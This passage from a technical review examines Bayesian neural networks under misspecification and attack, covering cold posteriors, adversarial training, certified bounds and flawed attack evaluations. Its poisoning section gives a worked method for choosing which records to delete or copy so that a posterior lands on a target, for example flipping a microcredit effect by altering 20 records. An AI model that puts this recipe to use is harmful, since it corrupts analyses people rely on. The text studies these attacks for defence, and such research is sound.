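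The choice of distance explains this. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a few extreme values can put a data set very far from what a model would produce. Total variation avoids this problem, because falsifying a tenth of the records moves the distribution of the data by at most 0.1, whatever the false values are. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) uses total variation and gives each observation its own weight. For large samples, its method approximately maximises the coarsened likelihood. But the method yields a single parameter estimate, so it makes maximum likelihood more robust and does not address how to average over models.

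Wang and colleagues keep the posterior and give each observation its own unknown weight. The prior on the weights then does much of the work, since without one the model could improve its fit by ignoring every inconvenient record. As an illustration, let each weight in the example of the ten observations have a gamma prior with mean 1 and variance 0.01. Given w, the expected weight of observation i is

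100 / (100 − log p(yᵢ | w))

The nine observations at 0 each have a log-density near −0.9 and keep a weight of 0.99. The observation at 100 has a log-density near −4,980, which reduces its weight to 0.02. Alternating between updating the mean and the weights does not require knowing in advance which record is corrupt, and the posterior mean settles at 0.20, compared with 9.09 before reweighting.

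### Cold posteriors

All of these repairs reduce the influence of the data. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues found that increasing it can improve predictions. They sampled from the posteriors of image and text classifiers at different temperatures. The ordinary posterior, at T = 1, often predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network, while posteriors at temperatures well below one predicted better. A cold posterior counts the evidence several times over and deliberately understates uncertainty, so the result was awkward for supporters of Bayesian averaging. If the model and the prior were right, T = 1 would be the best choice on average.

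Researchers have offered four main explanations, and each puts the fault somewhere else.

*A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (Aitchison, 2021) attributes the need for extra weight on the likelihood to how images are labelled. The makers of standard image datasets mostly keep images that several people labelled the same way. If three people label an image independently and each chooses "cat" with probability p, all three choose it with probability p³. The correct likelihood for an image that passed this test is therefore closer to the third power of the usual one. On this account, the extra weight corrects an error in the likelihood and is consistent with Bayesian inference.

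Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues blamed the cold posterior effect on data augmentation, which means training on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. Augmentation replaces the likelihood with a quantity that no longer corresponds to a probability of the labels. Their HMC experiments used no augmentation and showed little sign of the effect. But Nabarro and colleagues (2022) constructed valid likelihoods that include augmentation, and the effect persisted. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites other work from 2022 which found that the effect depended on the architecture, and that augmentation did not explain it in every model.

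Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the effect. Networks drawn from the usual Gaussian prior tend to put nearly all images into the same class, which doesn't match what people believe about image classifiers. Noci and colleagues (2021) tested the three explanations separately and found that artificial curation, augmentation and a bad prior could each produce the effect. They found no effect in a real curated data set, but the link with the prior was strong. They concluded that the effect probably has no single cause.

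The most general explanation is underfitting. In *The cold posterior effect indicates underfitting*, Zhang, Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2024) argue that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to the effect only if the ordinary posterior fits the data too loosely. They also point out that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood. In the normal-mean example, T = 0.1 gives the same answer as assuming from the start that the prior and the noise both have variance 0.1. This makes the effect less mysterious, but the main question is then why the original assumptions were too loose.

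The approximation can also be at fault. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) reports that variational inference can produce predictions that are too wide, although it has a reputation for being too narrow. In those cases, cooling may correct the approximation and provide little evidence about the true posterior.

Recent results differ on how much the temperature matters. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2025) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that in large samples, under suitable conditions, the likelihood weight hardly affects the averaged prediction. For example, when a normal mean is estimated from 10,000 observations, the predicted variance of the next observation is 1.0001 at a weight of 1 and 1.0010 at a weight of 0.1. *Priors Matter* (2025) mentions a large-sample result of this kind, then studies reinforcement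 learning, where an agent starts with little data and uses its uncertainty to decide what to try. On a set of small arcade games, with 50 runs at each of five temperatures, colder posteriors were clearly associated with higher scores.

These results are compatible. The proof requires enough data to determine the parameters, but even 60,000 images leave many directions in a neural network's parameter space undetermined, and the temperature can make a large difference there.

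### What a common weight leaves alone

As the last column of the table above shows, tempering only the likelihood leaves an undetermined parameter at its prior, while a cold posterior multiplies the parameter's variance by T. The parameter's likelihood is constant, so raising it to any power, whether 0.01 or 100, leaves it constant. Learned weights also leave the parameter at its prior, because an always-black pixel is black in every record. A cold posterior changes the variance because it also raises the prior to a power.

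Cooling should therefore help against the random parameters attached to always-black pixels. Izmailov and colleagues tested this at T = 0.01, which cuts the standard deviation of those parameters to a tenth. On corrupted MNIST digits, cooling helped under noise but lowered accuracy on the brightness and stripe corruptions. On CIFAR-10, it also helped under noise but clearly hurt performance on clean images.

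The gain under noise fits the diagnosis, because noise brightens the black pixels. The loss on clean images probably occurs because T shrinks the useful disagreement between networks by the same factor as the spread of the harmful parameters. As T approaches zero, the posterior contracts onto the MAP solution. The EmpCov prior is more selective, because it is narrowed only along directions in which the training images hardly vary.

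Reweighting also affects how well disagreement between models reveals an unusual input. In a linear model with an N(0, 1) prior on each parameter and unit noise, 1,000 observations might determine one parameter but not another. An input that uses the undetermined parameter should stand out because the models disagree about it. The table compares the variances of the two parameters.

| Change | Determined | Undetermined | Ratio |
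|---|---|---|---|
| All weights 0.1 | 0.0099 | 1 | 101 |
| None | 0.0010 | 1 | 1,001 |
| All weights 10 | 0.0001 | 1 | 10,001 |
| Cold posterior, T = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,001 |

Lowering the weights to guard against false records makes the unusual input stand out ten times less. Cooling does not change the ratio. In this linear model, a system that rejects the most uncertain 5 per cent of inputs would reject the same ones at any temperature. For a modeller who worries about both poisoning and evasion, a common weight may therefore help with one but make the other worse.

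Training weights also don't change when an attacker alters an input. If they have made the average safer at some inputs, a white-box attacker can look for inputs where they haven't.

### Poisoning as a choice of weights

Poisoning is the attack that data weights seem best suited to counter, but an attacker can use them too. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) study an attacker who can only delete or copy genuine records. This amounts to choosing a whole-number weight for each record's likelihood, and the unsuspecting victim then applies Bayes' rule to the altered data.

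The attacker first specifies a target posterior π_A, for example the original one with a single coefficient moved to zero. The task is then to choose the weights that minimise

KL(π_A ‖ π_b), subject to ∑ᵢ |bᵢ − 1| ≤ B and bᵢ ≤ L

Here π_b is the posterior under the weights b, B is the total number of deletions and extra copies, and L is the largest number of times any record may appear. If the weights could be fractions, the problem would be convex, so it would have no false minima to get stuck in. The derivative with respect to the weight of record i is

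E_b[log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] − E_A[log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)]

where E_b averages over the current posterior and E_A over the target. A record that the target explains better than the current posterior has a negative derivative, and copying it moves the posterior towards the target. A record with a positive derivative is worth deleting. The attacker can estimate both averages from samples and needs no formula for either distribution.

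For the normal mean, suppose the current posterior has mean μ and the target has mean μ_A and the same variance. The derivative is then (μ − μ_A)(yᵢ − (μ + μ_A)/2). An attacker who wants a higher mean copies the records above the midpoint of the two means and deletes those below it, starting with those farthest from it.

The final weights must be whole numbers, so Carreau and colleagues tried two methods. One solves the fractional problem and rounds the answer. The other changes one record at a time, re-estimating the derivative after each change. Both worked better than a single FGSM-style step, which overshot the target when the attacker could change many records. The table shows results for three regressions.

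| Data | Deletions and copies | Quantity attacked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 100 records | 30 | Slope | about 0.3 | about 0 |
| Boston house prices, 404 records | 30 | Coefficient for number of rooms | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Microcredit trial in Mexico, 16,560 records | 20 | Effect of credit on profit | −4.71 | 6.28 |

The microcredit result is the most striking because the attack involved only 20 records, 0.12 per cent of the data. The 95 per cent interval for the effect originally included zero, but after the attack it ran from 0.02 to 12.43, and a policymaker would probably conclude that microcredit raises profits. The attack also changed the sign of the estimate and made it look more certain, reducing the posterior standard deviation from 6.02 to 3.22.

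In the housing data, the coefficient for a house's age and most of the others hardly moved, so checking whether the rest of the model looks sensible would not expose the attack. The attacker did not need to know the prior either, since attacks computed under one prior and used against another still brought the rooms coefficient below 0.9.

An adversary can also target the uncertainty itself. In the simulated regression, 25 changes doubled the posterior standard deviation of the slope and 40 nearly tripled it. The slope's precision depends on the sum of bᵢxᵢ² over the records, so deleting the points with the largest inputs removes most of the information about the slope, and copying them makes the victim overconfident. Reducing the uncertainty was harder, and at least 35 changes lowered the standard deviation by only about a quarter.

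Low noise and strong priors limited the attacks. With 10 changes to 100 records, the attacker achieved almost nothing when the noise was low, because records that all agree leave little to select from. When Carreau and colleagues gave the rooms coefficient a prior with mean 3 and variance 0.01, the attack reduced the coefficient only to 1.38. But this prior was centred close to the answer from the clean data. An equally strong prior centred on a wrong value would limit the effect of genuine evidence just as much.

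The experiments also assume a powerful attacker who can see the whole data set and remove other people's records. Someone who can only contribute data to a public collection could copy records but not delete them. The attacked models were regressions with at most a few dozen parameters. Carreau and colleagues say their method could attack deep Bayesian models, but they did not try it because no single parameter of such a model means much.

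### Poison that fits

The repairs described earlier would do little against this attack. Tempering helps most with the false certainty. In the microcredit regression, the prior is so wide that giving every record the same weight would leave the estimate at 6.28. A weight of 0.5 would widen the interval to roughly −2.6 to 15.2, which includes zero again, so the policymaker would no longer see a reliable effect. The attacker could respond by changing more records.

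Weights that depend on fit do worse. A copied record is genuine and fits exactly as well as the original. If the original is an outlier, learned weights would discount both copies, but an attacker who expects this can copy several moderate records instead. Deleted records can't be weighted at all, because their likelihoods can't be computed without them. Removing duplicates would undo the copying but would also remove real duplicates, and Carreau and colleagues note that the attack can proceed by deletion alone.

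Discounting badly fitting records can also bias an analysis in the same direction as an attack. In the microcredit data, one business in the treated group is an extreme outlier, and the attack removed it when allowed a single deletion and given a sufficiently ambitious target. Discounting would reduce that record's influence too. Either change improves the analysis if the record is a typing error but biases it if the business is real, and the record fits equally badly in both cases.

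An attacker can also choose false records that fit well enough to keep some of their weight. In the example with learned weights and the gamma prior, suppose an attacker who knows the method replaces one of the ten observations. The value of 100 moved the posterior mean to only 0.20. As the false value moves away from the others, its effect on the mean first grows with the distance and then shrinks as its weight falls. The attacker does best with a value of about 15, which keeps a weight of 0.5 and moves the mean to 0.71. The learned weights therefore limit how far a single false record can move the mean. Without them, the same value would have moved it to 1.36, and larger values would have moved it without limit.

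An attacker can get around the ceiling by adding many records that are each only slightly wrong. If there are nine genuine observations at 0 and the attacker adds nine at 1, one standard deviation away, the ordinary posterior mean is 0.47. The genuine and false records are then about equally far from the estimate, and all eighteen keep a weight of 0.99. If the false records outnumber the genuine ones, the genuine ones fit worse and lose slightly more weight. Fit measures only how well a record agrees with the majority, so it reliably identifies corrupt records only when they are few and far from the rest.

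## Putting the attacker into the model

Likelihood weights do not directly protect against an input altered after training. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, trace the problem to a likelihood that leaves out the attacker. On this view, an attack is a severe form of misspecification. Coarsened posteriors allow for small errors of any kind, but Arce and colleagues argue that attacks have a known structure, which the modeller should describe explicitly.

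The modeller can represent the attacker with an adversarial channel, p(x′ | x, w), the probability that an attacker who starts from the clean input x submits x′. The channel may depend on the network's weights w because an attacker can tailor the change to a particular network. It can be plain noise, the output of projected gradient descent (PGD) with noise added, a mixture of several attacks, or a second neural network that produces perturbations. The modeller can use the channel either during prediction or during training.

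### Working back to the clean input

Suppose the system learned from clean data and now receives x′. If an attack leaves the true label unchanged, y still depends on the clean input x, which the system does not see. The prediction therefore averages over x as well as w:

p(y | x′, D) = ∫∫ p(y | x, w) p(x, w | x′, D) dx dw

With p(x) for the distribution of clean inputs, Bayes' rule gives

p(x, w | x′, D) ∝ p(x′ | x, w) p(x) p(w | D)

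Integrating over x gives each model's new posterior weight:

p(w | x′, D) ∝ m_w(x′) p(w | D), where m_w(x′) = ∫ p(x′ | x, w) p(x) dx

When the average accounts for the attacker, a model w gains weight if the received input is more probable under it. Standard averaging leaves the weights at p(w | D), which is correct only if the choice of input is independent of w given D.

Suppose models A and B have equal posterior weights. A clean image is equally likely to show a 1 or a 7, and on clean images both models give the right digit a probability of 0.95. The system receives an odd image x′, for which A gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.05 and B gives it 0.65. The ordinary average probability of a 1 is 0.35, so the system answers 7.

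The modeller assumes an attacker who knows which model is right and tries to fool it. Submitting x′ in place of a 1 would fool A, and submitting it in place of a 7 would fool B, though less thoroughly. The third column of the table gives the corresponding probabilities.

| Model | Clean image | Chance that the attacker submits x′ | Probability given x′ | Model's probability of a 1 on the clean image |
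|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.95 |
| A | 7 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.95 |
| B | 7 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.05 |

Each row starts with a probability of 0.25. Multiplying that by the value in the third column and rescaling gives the fourth column. A's weight rises to 0.75, and the probability that the clean image was a 1 also happens to be 0.75. The new prediction is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725, so the system answers 1.

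Arce and colleagues call this the online defence. Their offline version, which needs less computation, infers the clean image separately under each model but leaves the model weights unchanged, giving 0.60 here. The two versions give the same result if the channel is the same for every w, as it is for plain noise or for an attacker who knows no more about w than the modeller does.

Learning p(x) is hard for images, so Arce and colleagues replace it with a sample of stored training images. The networks then classify these stored images instead of x′. The method also needs the value of p(x′ | x, w), but many attacks are programs that produce an x′ without giving its probability. Arce and colleagues leave that case to future work. With a single model, Gaussian noise as the channel and a flat p(x), their formula reduces to randomised smoothing, an existing defence that averages predictions over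 many noisy copies of the input.

### Averaging each likelihood over attacks

The second defence uses the channel in training. It replaces the likelihood of each observation with its average over the attacks that might have altered the input:

r_w(yᵢ | xᵢ) = ∫ p(yᵢ | x′, w) p(x′ | xᵢ, w) dx′

p_R(w | D) ∝ p(w) ∏ᵢ r_w(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The system then makes predictions in the ordinary way, with p_R as the posterior and x′ as the input.

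Suppose models A and B start with equal prior weights, and a training image shows a 1. The ordinary likelihood is 0.95 under both models, so their weights would stay equal after any number of such images. Now assume an attacker who leaves the image alone half the time and otherwise turns it into x′. The averaged likelihood is (0.95 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5 under A and (0.95 + 0.65)/2 = 0.8 under B, so ten such images give odds of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 to 1, in favor of B.

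This defence can therefore affect parameters that clean data leave undetermined, which likelihood weights cannot do. If a pixel is black in all the clean data but the channel sometimes brightens it, the averaged likelihood depends on that pixel's parameter, and harmful values lose posterior weight. The defence works only along directions in which the channel moves the inputs.

Arce and colleagues use a linear regression with one input to prove that the two defences generally give different predictions. Suppose the clean input and the attacker's noise both have variance one. If the system receives x′ = 2, the first defence estimates that the clean input was 1, with a variance of 0.5, and predicts from that. The second predicts from 2 itself, using a coefficient whose posterior already allows for noisy inputs. The second defence also treats each training label as if it came from the altered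 input, although the labels belong to clean ones. This simplification lets the system skip the search for the clean input.

### From random attacks to the worst case

Adversarial training is the standard defence for a single network. At each training step, it looks for the most damaging version of each image within the perturbation limit and trains the network on that version. Arce and colleagues derive it from the averaged likelihood in three steps:

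1. Let the channel put all its probability on xᵢ*(w), the point within ε of xᵢ where the loss is greatest. The averaged likelihood becomes p(yᵢ | xᵢ*(w), w).
2. Use a flat prior, so that p_R(w | D) is proportional to the product of these terms.
3. Replace the posterior with its MAP solution. Maximising the product is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms.

The result is the usual objective of adversarial training:

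min_w ∑ᵢ max −log p(yᵢ | z, w), with the maximum over all z within ε of xᵢ

Arce and colleagues' algorithm lies between the average and the worst case. They fit the posterior by variational inference and, for convenience, replace the logarithm of the averaged likelihood with the average of the logarithms. A Gibbs posterior, in which a chosen loss replaces the negative log-likelihood, maximises this simpler objective. Averaging the logarithms gives more weight to a model's worst failures. For the training image of a 1, the averaged likelihood favours B over A by 1.6 to 1, the average logarithm by 3.6 to 1, and the worst case by 13 to 1.

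*How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds a parameter, γ, that moves the attacker along this range. The attacker draws a perturbation η within the limit with a density proportional to exp(γL), where L is the loss at x + η. At γ = 0 this is uniform noise, and as γ grows it approaches the worst case. If an attacker facing A could choose only between the clean 1 and x′, it would choose x′ with a probability of 57 per cent at γ = 0.1 and 95 per cent at γ = 1. Ding and colleagues train one network against this attacker and put no distribution on the network's parameters.

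The reverse combination keeps the worst-case attack and a full posterior. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, worked it out for linear models, where the worst attack has an exact formula. To change the prediction wᵀx as much as possible with a perturbation of length δ, the attacker moves x along w, which shifts the prediction by δ‖w‖. The loss for one observation, apart from a constant, becomes

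(|y − wᵀx| + δ‖w‖)² / (2σ²)

If w = (3, 4), its length is 5, so with δ = 0.1 a prediction error of 1 grows by 0.1 × 5 to 1.5, and its square grows from 1 to 2.25. Using this loss in Bayes' rule gives what Sabanayagam and colleagues call the robust posterior.

Expanding the square gives a term δ²‖w‖²/(2σ²) for every observation, which acts like a zero-mean Gaussian prior that tightens as data accumulate. Suppose an input is zero throughout 1,000 training records, the noise and prior variances are both one, and δ = 0.1. The variance of that input's coefficient stays at 1 under the ordinary posterior but is at most 1/(1 + 1,000 × 0.01), or about 0.091, under the robust posterior.

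Sabanayagam and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the expected loss on new data, including data under attacks of a different size from those assumed in training. The bounds apply to the average of the separate models' losses under attack and, by Jensen's inequality, to the loss of the averaged prediction. They do not guarantee an accurate prediction for any particular input, and they assume that the labels come from a linear model with Gaussian noise.

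### Certified bounds for neural networks

For a neural network, finding the worst perturbation exactly is computationally intractable. PGD finds a bad one, but a stronger attack may exist. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, instead compute a limit that no attack can exceed. Their robust likelihood is

p(y | x, w) = E_ε[ min p(y | x′, w) ], with the minimum over all x′ within ε of x

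The attack is the worst possible for its size ε, but ε is random. In the main experiments, each likelihood weights the clean image by 0.25 and the worst case at a fixed size by 0.75.

Interval bound propagation bounds the minimum by following a range of values through the network. Suppose two pixels each lie within 0.1 of 0.5, and a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂. The midpoint is −0.5 and the sum can move by at most 0.2 + 0.3, so it lies between −1 and 0. After the ReLU, the neuron outputs zero whatever the attacker does. Repeating this for every layer gives a lower limit on the score of the true class and upper limits on the others. These limits are valid but often loose, because the method allows every neuron to reach its extreme at once, which a single input usually cannot cause.

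Wicker and colleagues certify a BNN by computing these limits for each sampled network and averaging the resulting class probabilities. If the true class still has the highest average probability, no allowed perturbation can change the averaged prediction's label. The guarantee is exact for a fixed set of sampled networks, but it covers only the label, not the reported uncertainty.

They compared three kinds of training on MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.1 per pixel. With the standard likelihood, interval bounds certified none of the test images, even for HMC, which resisted PGD fairly well. Training on PGD attacks raised accuracy under PGD to about 80 per cent, but the bounds still certified nothing. Training on the interval bounds themselves gave similar accuracy under PGD, and the bounds then certified about 75 per cent of the images with the best inference method, SWAG. They certified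 up to 73 per cent on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and about 50 per cent on CIFAR-10, where the limit was only 1/255 per pixel.

The bounds may be too loose, so a score of zero does not mean that an attack exists for every image. Training on interval bounds also favours networks that interval bounds can certify. Wicker and colleagues therefore checked the results with a tighter method, and the average provably safe distance around an image still roughly doubled. The networks were small, and those trained on the digits had a single hidden layer.

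Wicker and colleagues call their robust likelihood a well-defined probability, but it does not sum to one over the labels. Suppose the only labels are 1 and 7, and an attack within the limit can move a network's probability for 1 anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95. The worst-case probability is then 0.05 for each label, and the two sum to only 0.1 because the worst attack depends on the true label. The same problem affects Arce and colleagues' training defence when its attacks use the label, as they do in adversarial training. Such methods produce Gibbs posteriors, which are legitimate but no longer follow from the rules of probability alone.

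### A sampler without a posterior

Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, had already proposed a distribution over attacks together with a distribution over networks. They objected that defending against the worst case within a preset limit ignores attackers who go beyond it. Their method alternates between two random draws. The learner draws parameters w given an altered dataset D̃, and the adversary draws a new altered dataset given w:

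p(w | D̃) ∝ exp(−ℓ_w(D̃)) p(w)

p(D̃ | w, D) ∝ exp(ℓ_w(D̃) − αc(D̃, D))

Here ℓ_w(D̃) is the network's total loss on the altered data, c is the cost of altering the data, and α sets how much that cost matters. This alternation has the form of Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn given the others. Gibbs sampling yields samples from a joint distribution only if both conditional distributions come from that joint distribution.

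Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution agrees with both the learner's rule and the adversary's. Any joint distribution that agrees with the learner's rule must have the form exp(−ℓ_w(D̃)) p(w) g(D̃), where g does not depend on w. Matching the adversary's rule would require g to be proportional to exp(2ℓ_w(D̃) − αc(D̃, D)), which does depend on w. The rules conflict because a high loss makes a pairing of network and dataset less probable under the learner's rule and more probable under the adversary's.

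The alternation may still stabilise and train useful networks, but the spread of the sampled networks is not posterior uncertainty under any model. Arce and colleagues say that their criticism is formal and does not concern the method's practical value. A peer reviewer of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* described its results on clothing images and traffic signs as only slightly better than those of other defences. Wicker and colleagues add that sampling attacks from a distribution gives no worst-case guarantee.

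### Experiments with the adversarial channel

Arce and colleagues tested their defences mainly on small BNNs fitted with mean-field variational inference. On MNIST, they limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 2. Their attacks included PGD with 50 steps and Feng and colleagues' PGD+, with 25 steps on the loss and 25 on the entropy.

The mixed channel added only a little noise to 40 per cent of the training images and divided the rest equally among three one-step attacks with different objectives. In another version, a second network learned to generate attacks on half of the images while the BNN trained against it. The baseline was adversarial training on an equal mix of clean images and one-step attacks, without noise. The table gives accuracy and average loss in nats.

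| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, PGD+ | Loss, clean | Loss, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 53% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 60% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| One-step attack with noise, half clean | 96% | 67% | 84% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixed channel | 97% | 70% | 87% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned attacker, half clean | 96% | 60% | 83% | 0.38 | 4.64 |
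| At prediction, online | 89% | 81% | 84% | 3.46 | 4.10 |
| At prediction, offline | 87% | 77% | 85% | 10.18 | 10.71 |

The training defences carried over to attacks not used in training. The mixed channel contained no attack with more than one step, yet accuracy under a 50-step attack was 70 per cent. The result for the learned attacker, 60 per cent, is better evidence, because nobody specified a gradient attack in advance. But all the test attacks followed gradients within the same kind of distance limit, so the experiments do not show how well these defences would work against a different kind of change, such as a rotation.

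Calibration improved but remained poor. Giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 would produce a loss of log 10, or 2.30 nats, and under PGD every defence in the table had a higher loss, including the mixed channel at 2.88. The defences at prediction exceeded 2.30 nats even on clean images, which means that their few errors came with extreme confidence. Much of their robustness may come from classifying only stored images, a method that also limits accuracy on clean images.

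Arce and colleagues attribute the gap between 14 and 67 per cent to modelling the attack as random. The gap could also arise because noise repairs a weakness of one-step training. Ding and colleagues cite earlier work in which a random start made ordinary, non-Bayesian one-step adversarial training as effective as training with PGD. However, when Arce and colleagues trained the baseline on multi-step attacks, its accuracy under PGD was still only 15 per cent, which counts against this explanation. That accuracy is low enough to raise doubts about the baseline itself, since Wicker and colleagues' PGD-trained networks reached about 80 per cent, although under a different distance limit. The reported standard deviations also come from three test sets, so they do not show how much the results vary when training is repeated.

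On a regression dataset of wine ratings, PGD raised the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.19. The error under PGD was 6.46 with adversarial training, 1.09 with the mixed channel and 0.90 with the learned attacker. On California house prices, however, the mixed channel's error under PGD was 0.52, compared with 0.43 for no defence, and the mixed channel helped only against PGD+.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. Under PGD, the mixed channel scored 79 per cent, adversarial training 73 per cent and the undefended network 44 per cent. But 50 steps did hardly more damage than one to any of them, which suggests that the attack was weak. With a larger network, ResNet-18, adversarial training reached only 41 per cent on clean images, so it was not a useful comparison.

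On MNIST, the mixed channel raised the time per training step from 2.5 to 4.7 milliseconds but did not slow prediction. The online defence left training unchanged but raised the time per prediction from 1.6 milliseconds to about 2.5 seconds, even with only five sampled networks and 100 stored images. For the small regressions, a prediction took about five times as long as usual.

### Guessing the attacker

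One objection is that these methods protect only against the attacker the modeller imagined. In the example with the two digits, the system answered 1 because the modeller assumed that x′ was more often an altered 1. If the modeller had swapped the two chances for each model in the table, the probability of a 1 would have been 0.275 and the system would have answered 7, even though the image, the models and the training data were the same.

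An attacker who learns the modeller's assumption can exploit it. If the system now classifies x′ as a 1, the attacker can submit x′ whenever the clean image is a 7. Arce and colleagues describe the channel as the attacker's mixed strategy, a game-theoretic term for choosing among actions at random, but the attacker can change that strategy after the modeller has fixed the channel. The training defence is less exposed to this because the BNN also has to classify the attacked images correctly itself, and a learned attacker keeps adapting until training ends.

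Every alternative also makes some assumption. Standard averaging in effect assumes that nobody alters the inputs, which is the worst guess if someone does. Worst-case training and certificates don't require a guess about what the attacker does within the limit, but they still require one about the limit itself. When Wicker and colleagues trained with a smaller limit than the one they tested, certified accuracy fell, and a limit that was much too large could also make training worse. They also tried treating the limit as exponentially distributed. This raised accuracy under PGD by about 5 points when they trained on PGD attacks, but it weakened the certified bounds when they trained on those bounds.

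Clean data cannot properly settle which of several channels to assume, even if a Bayesian treats the channel as one more unknown. In the defence at prediction, clean training data have the same probability under every channel, so the posterior over channels equals the prior. In the defence during training, clean data favour the channel with no attacker. Model B, for example, gives each label a probability of 0.95 without an attack and 0.8 under the assumed attack, so 100 clean images would favour "no attacker" by about 29 million to one. The modeller therefore has to set the probability of an attack by judgement or learn it from records of real attacks.

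## Tests of the averaged label under attack

If averaging alone protects against attack, an ordinary BNN should classify attacked inputs correctly without special training. Carbone and colleagues reported that it did. They attacked 500 MNIST digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.1, and the HMC average classified 96.0 per cent correctly under the one-step FGSM attack and 97.0 per cent under the multi-step PGD attack. Feng and colleagues found errors in the attacks in the published code and ran corrected versions.

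| Inference method | Attack | Reported robust accuracy | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

On unaltered digits, the re-evaluated networks scored 95.89 per cent with HMC and 97.35 per cent with variational inference.

Besides making the corrections, the re-evaluation appears to have allowed changes of 0.3 per pixel instead of 0.1, and its PGD took 40 steps instead of 15. The table doesn't separate the effect of these changes from the effect of the errors. The re-evaluation is still strong evidence that these networks are vulnerable at 0.3, because each successful attack produces a misclassified image within that limit. It is weaker evidence about 0.1, but failed attacks at that limit don't prove the networks are robust there, since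 the attacks may simply have been bad.

The original results already gave reason to doubt the gradient attacks. Carbone and colleagues also tried a random attack, which added or subtracted 0.1 at each pixel by chance. It cut the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 85.0 per cent, lower than either gradient attack did. PGD, normally the stronger attack, did less damage than FGSM in three of the four comparisons. Carbone and colleagues took the success of the random attack as a sign that the gradients vanish, as their theorem predicts, but faulty gradient attacks would produce the same pattern.

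### Following the average gradient

The attacks followed the average of the networks' separate loss gradients instead of the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. This is the weaker objective and can even send the attack in the wrong direction.

Suppose models A and B have equal posterior weights, and an attacker can set one feature, s, to any value between −1 and 1. The log-odds of the true class are 3 − 4s under model A and −2 + s under model B.

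| s | True class under A | True class under B | Averaged probability | Average of the two losses | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.999 | 0.047 | 0.523 | 1.525 | 0.648 |
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.119 | 0.536 | 1.088 | 0.624 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 1.313 |

At s = 0 the averaged label is correct. Moving to s = 1 would make it wrong, because A's log-odds fall four times as fast as B's rise. But B is already wrong at s = 0, so its loss dominates the average of the losses, which has a slope of −0.35. An attacker who follows that slope lowers s, which makes B's prediction worse and A's more confident, and the label stays correct. The loss of the averaged prediction has a slope of +0.07, so an attacker who follows it reaches s = 1. More steps would not help the first attacker, because the average of the losses is highest at s = −1.

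The choice of gradient matters less at the start of an attack on a clean MNIST digit, because the sampled networks probably all classify the digit correctly and confidently. Averaged gradients can also be effective. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) note in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* that earlier researchers had successfully attacked BNNs by approximating the gradient with several posterior samples. This error alone is therefore unlikely to explain robust accuracies above 90 per cent.

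### Applying softmax twice

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, zₖ for each class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each exp(zₖ) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Attack software for ordinary networks takes logits as input and applies softmax itself. A BNN has to apply softmax before it averages, so its output is already a set of probabilities, and the standard software applies softmax to them a second time.

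With ten classes, a probability of 1 for the true class then becomes e/(e + 9), or 0.232. If the network instead puts all its probability on a wrong class, the true class's probability rises from 0 to 1/(e + 9), or 0.085. The loss that the attacker tries to raise therefore stays between 1.46 and 2.46 nats, although the real loss ranges from zero to infinity.

Feng and colleagues found this mistake in every earlier implementation they examined and say it weakens the attack. How much it weakens FGSM is less clear, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient. With two classes, the loss rises whenever the averaged probability of the true class falls, with or without the second softmax, so the gradient signs are the same. With ten classes, the second softmax also makes the loss depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes, which may make the attack less effective.

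### Gradients that round to zero

The networks also produced very large logits, which caused numerical underflow. Suppose the logit of the true class is 110 above all the others. Each wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The true class gets a probability of exactly one, so the computed gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged, which counts as a success for the defence.

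According to Feng and colleagues, the gradients were zero for a large fraction of the samples. That would explain why reported accuracy under attack was so close to the roughly 95 per cent on clean digits, and why random changes did more damage than the attack. They corrected this by dividing the logits by 100 while computing the attack. In the example, this reduces the gap from 110 to 1.1 and gives a usable gradient. They then tested the altered images on the original network, so the rescaling could not create a false success.

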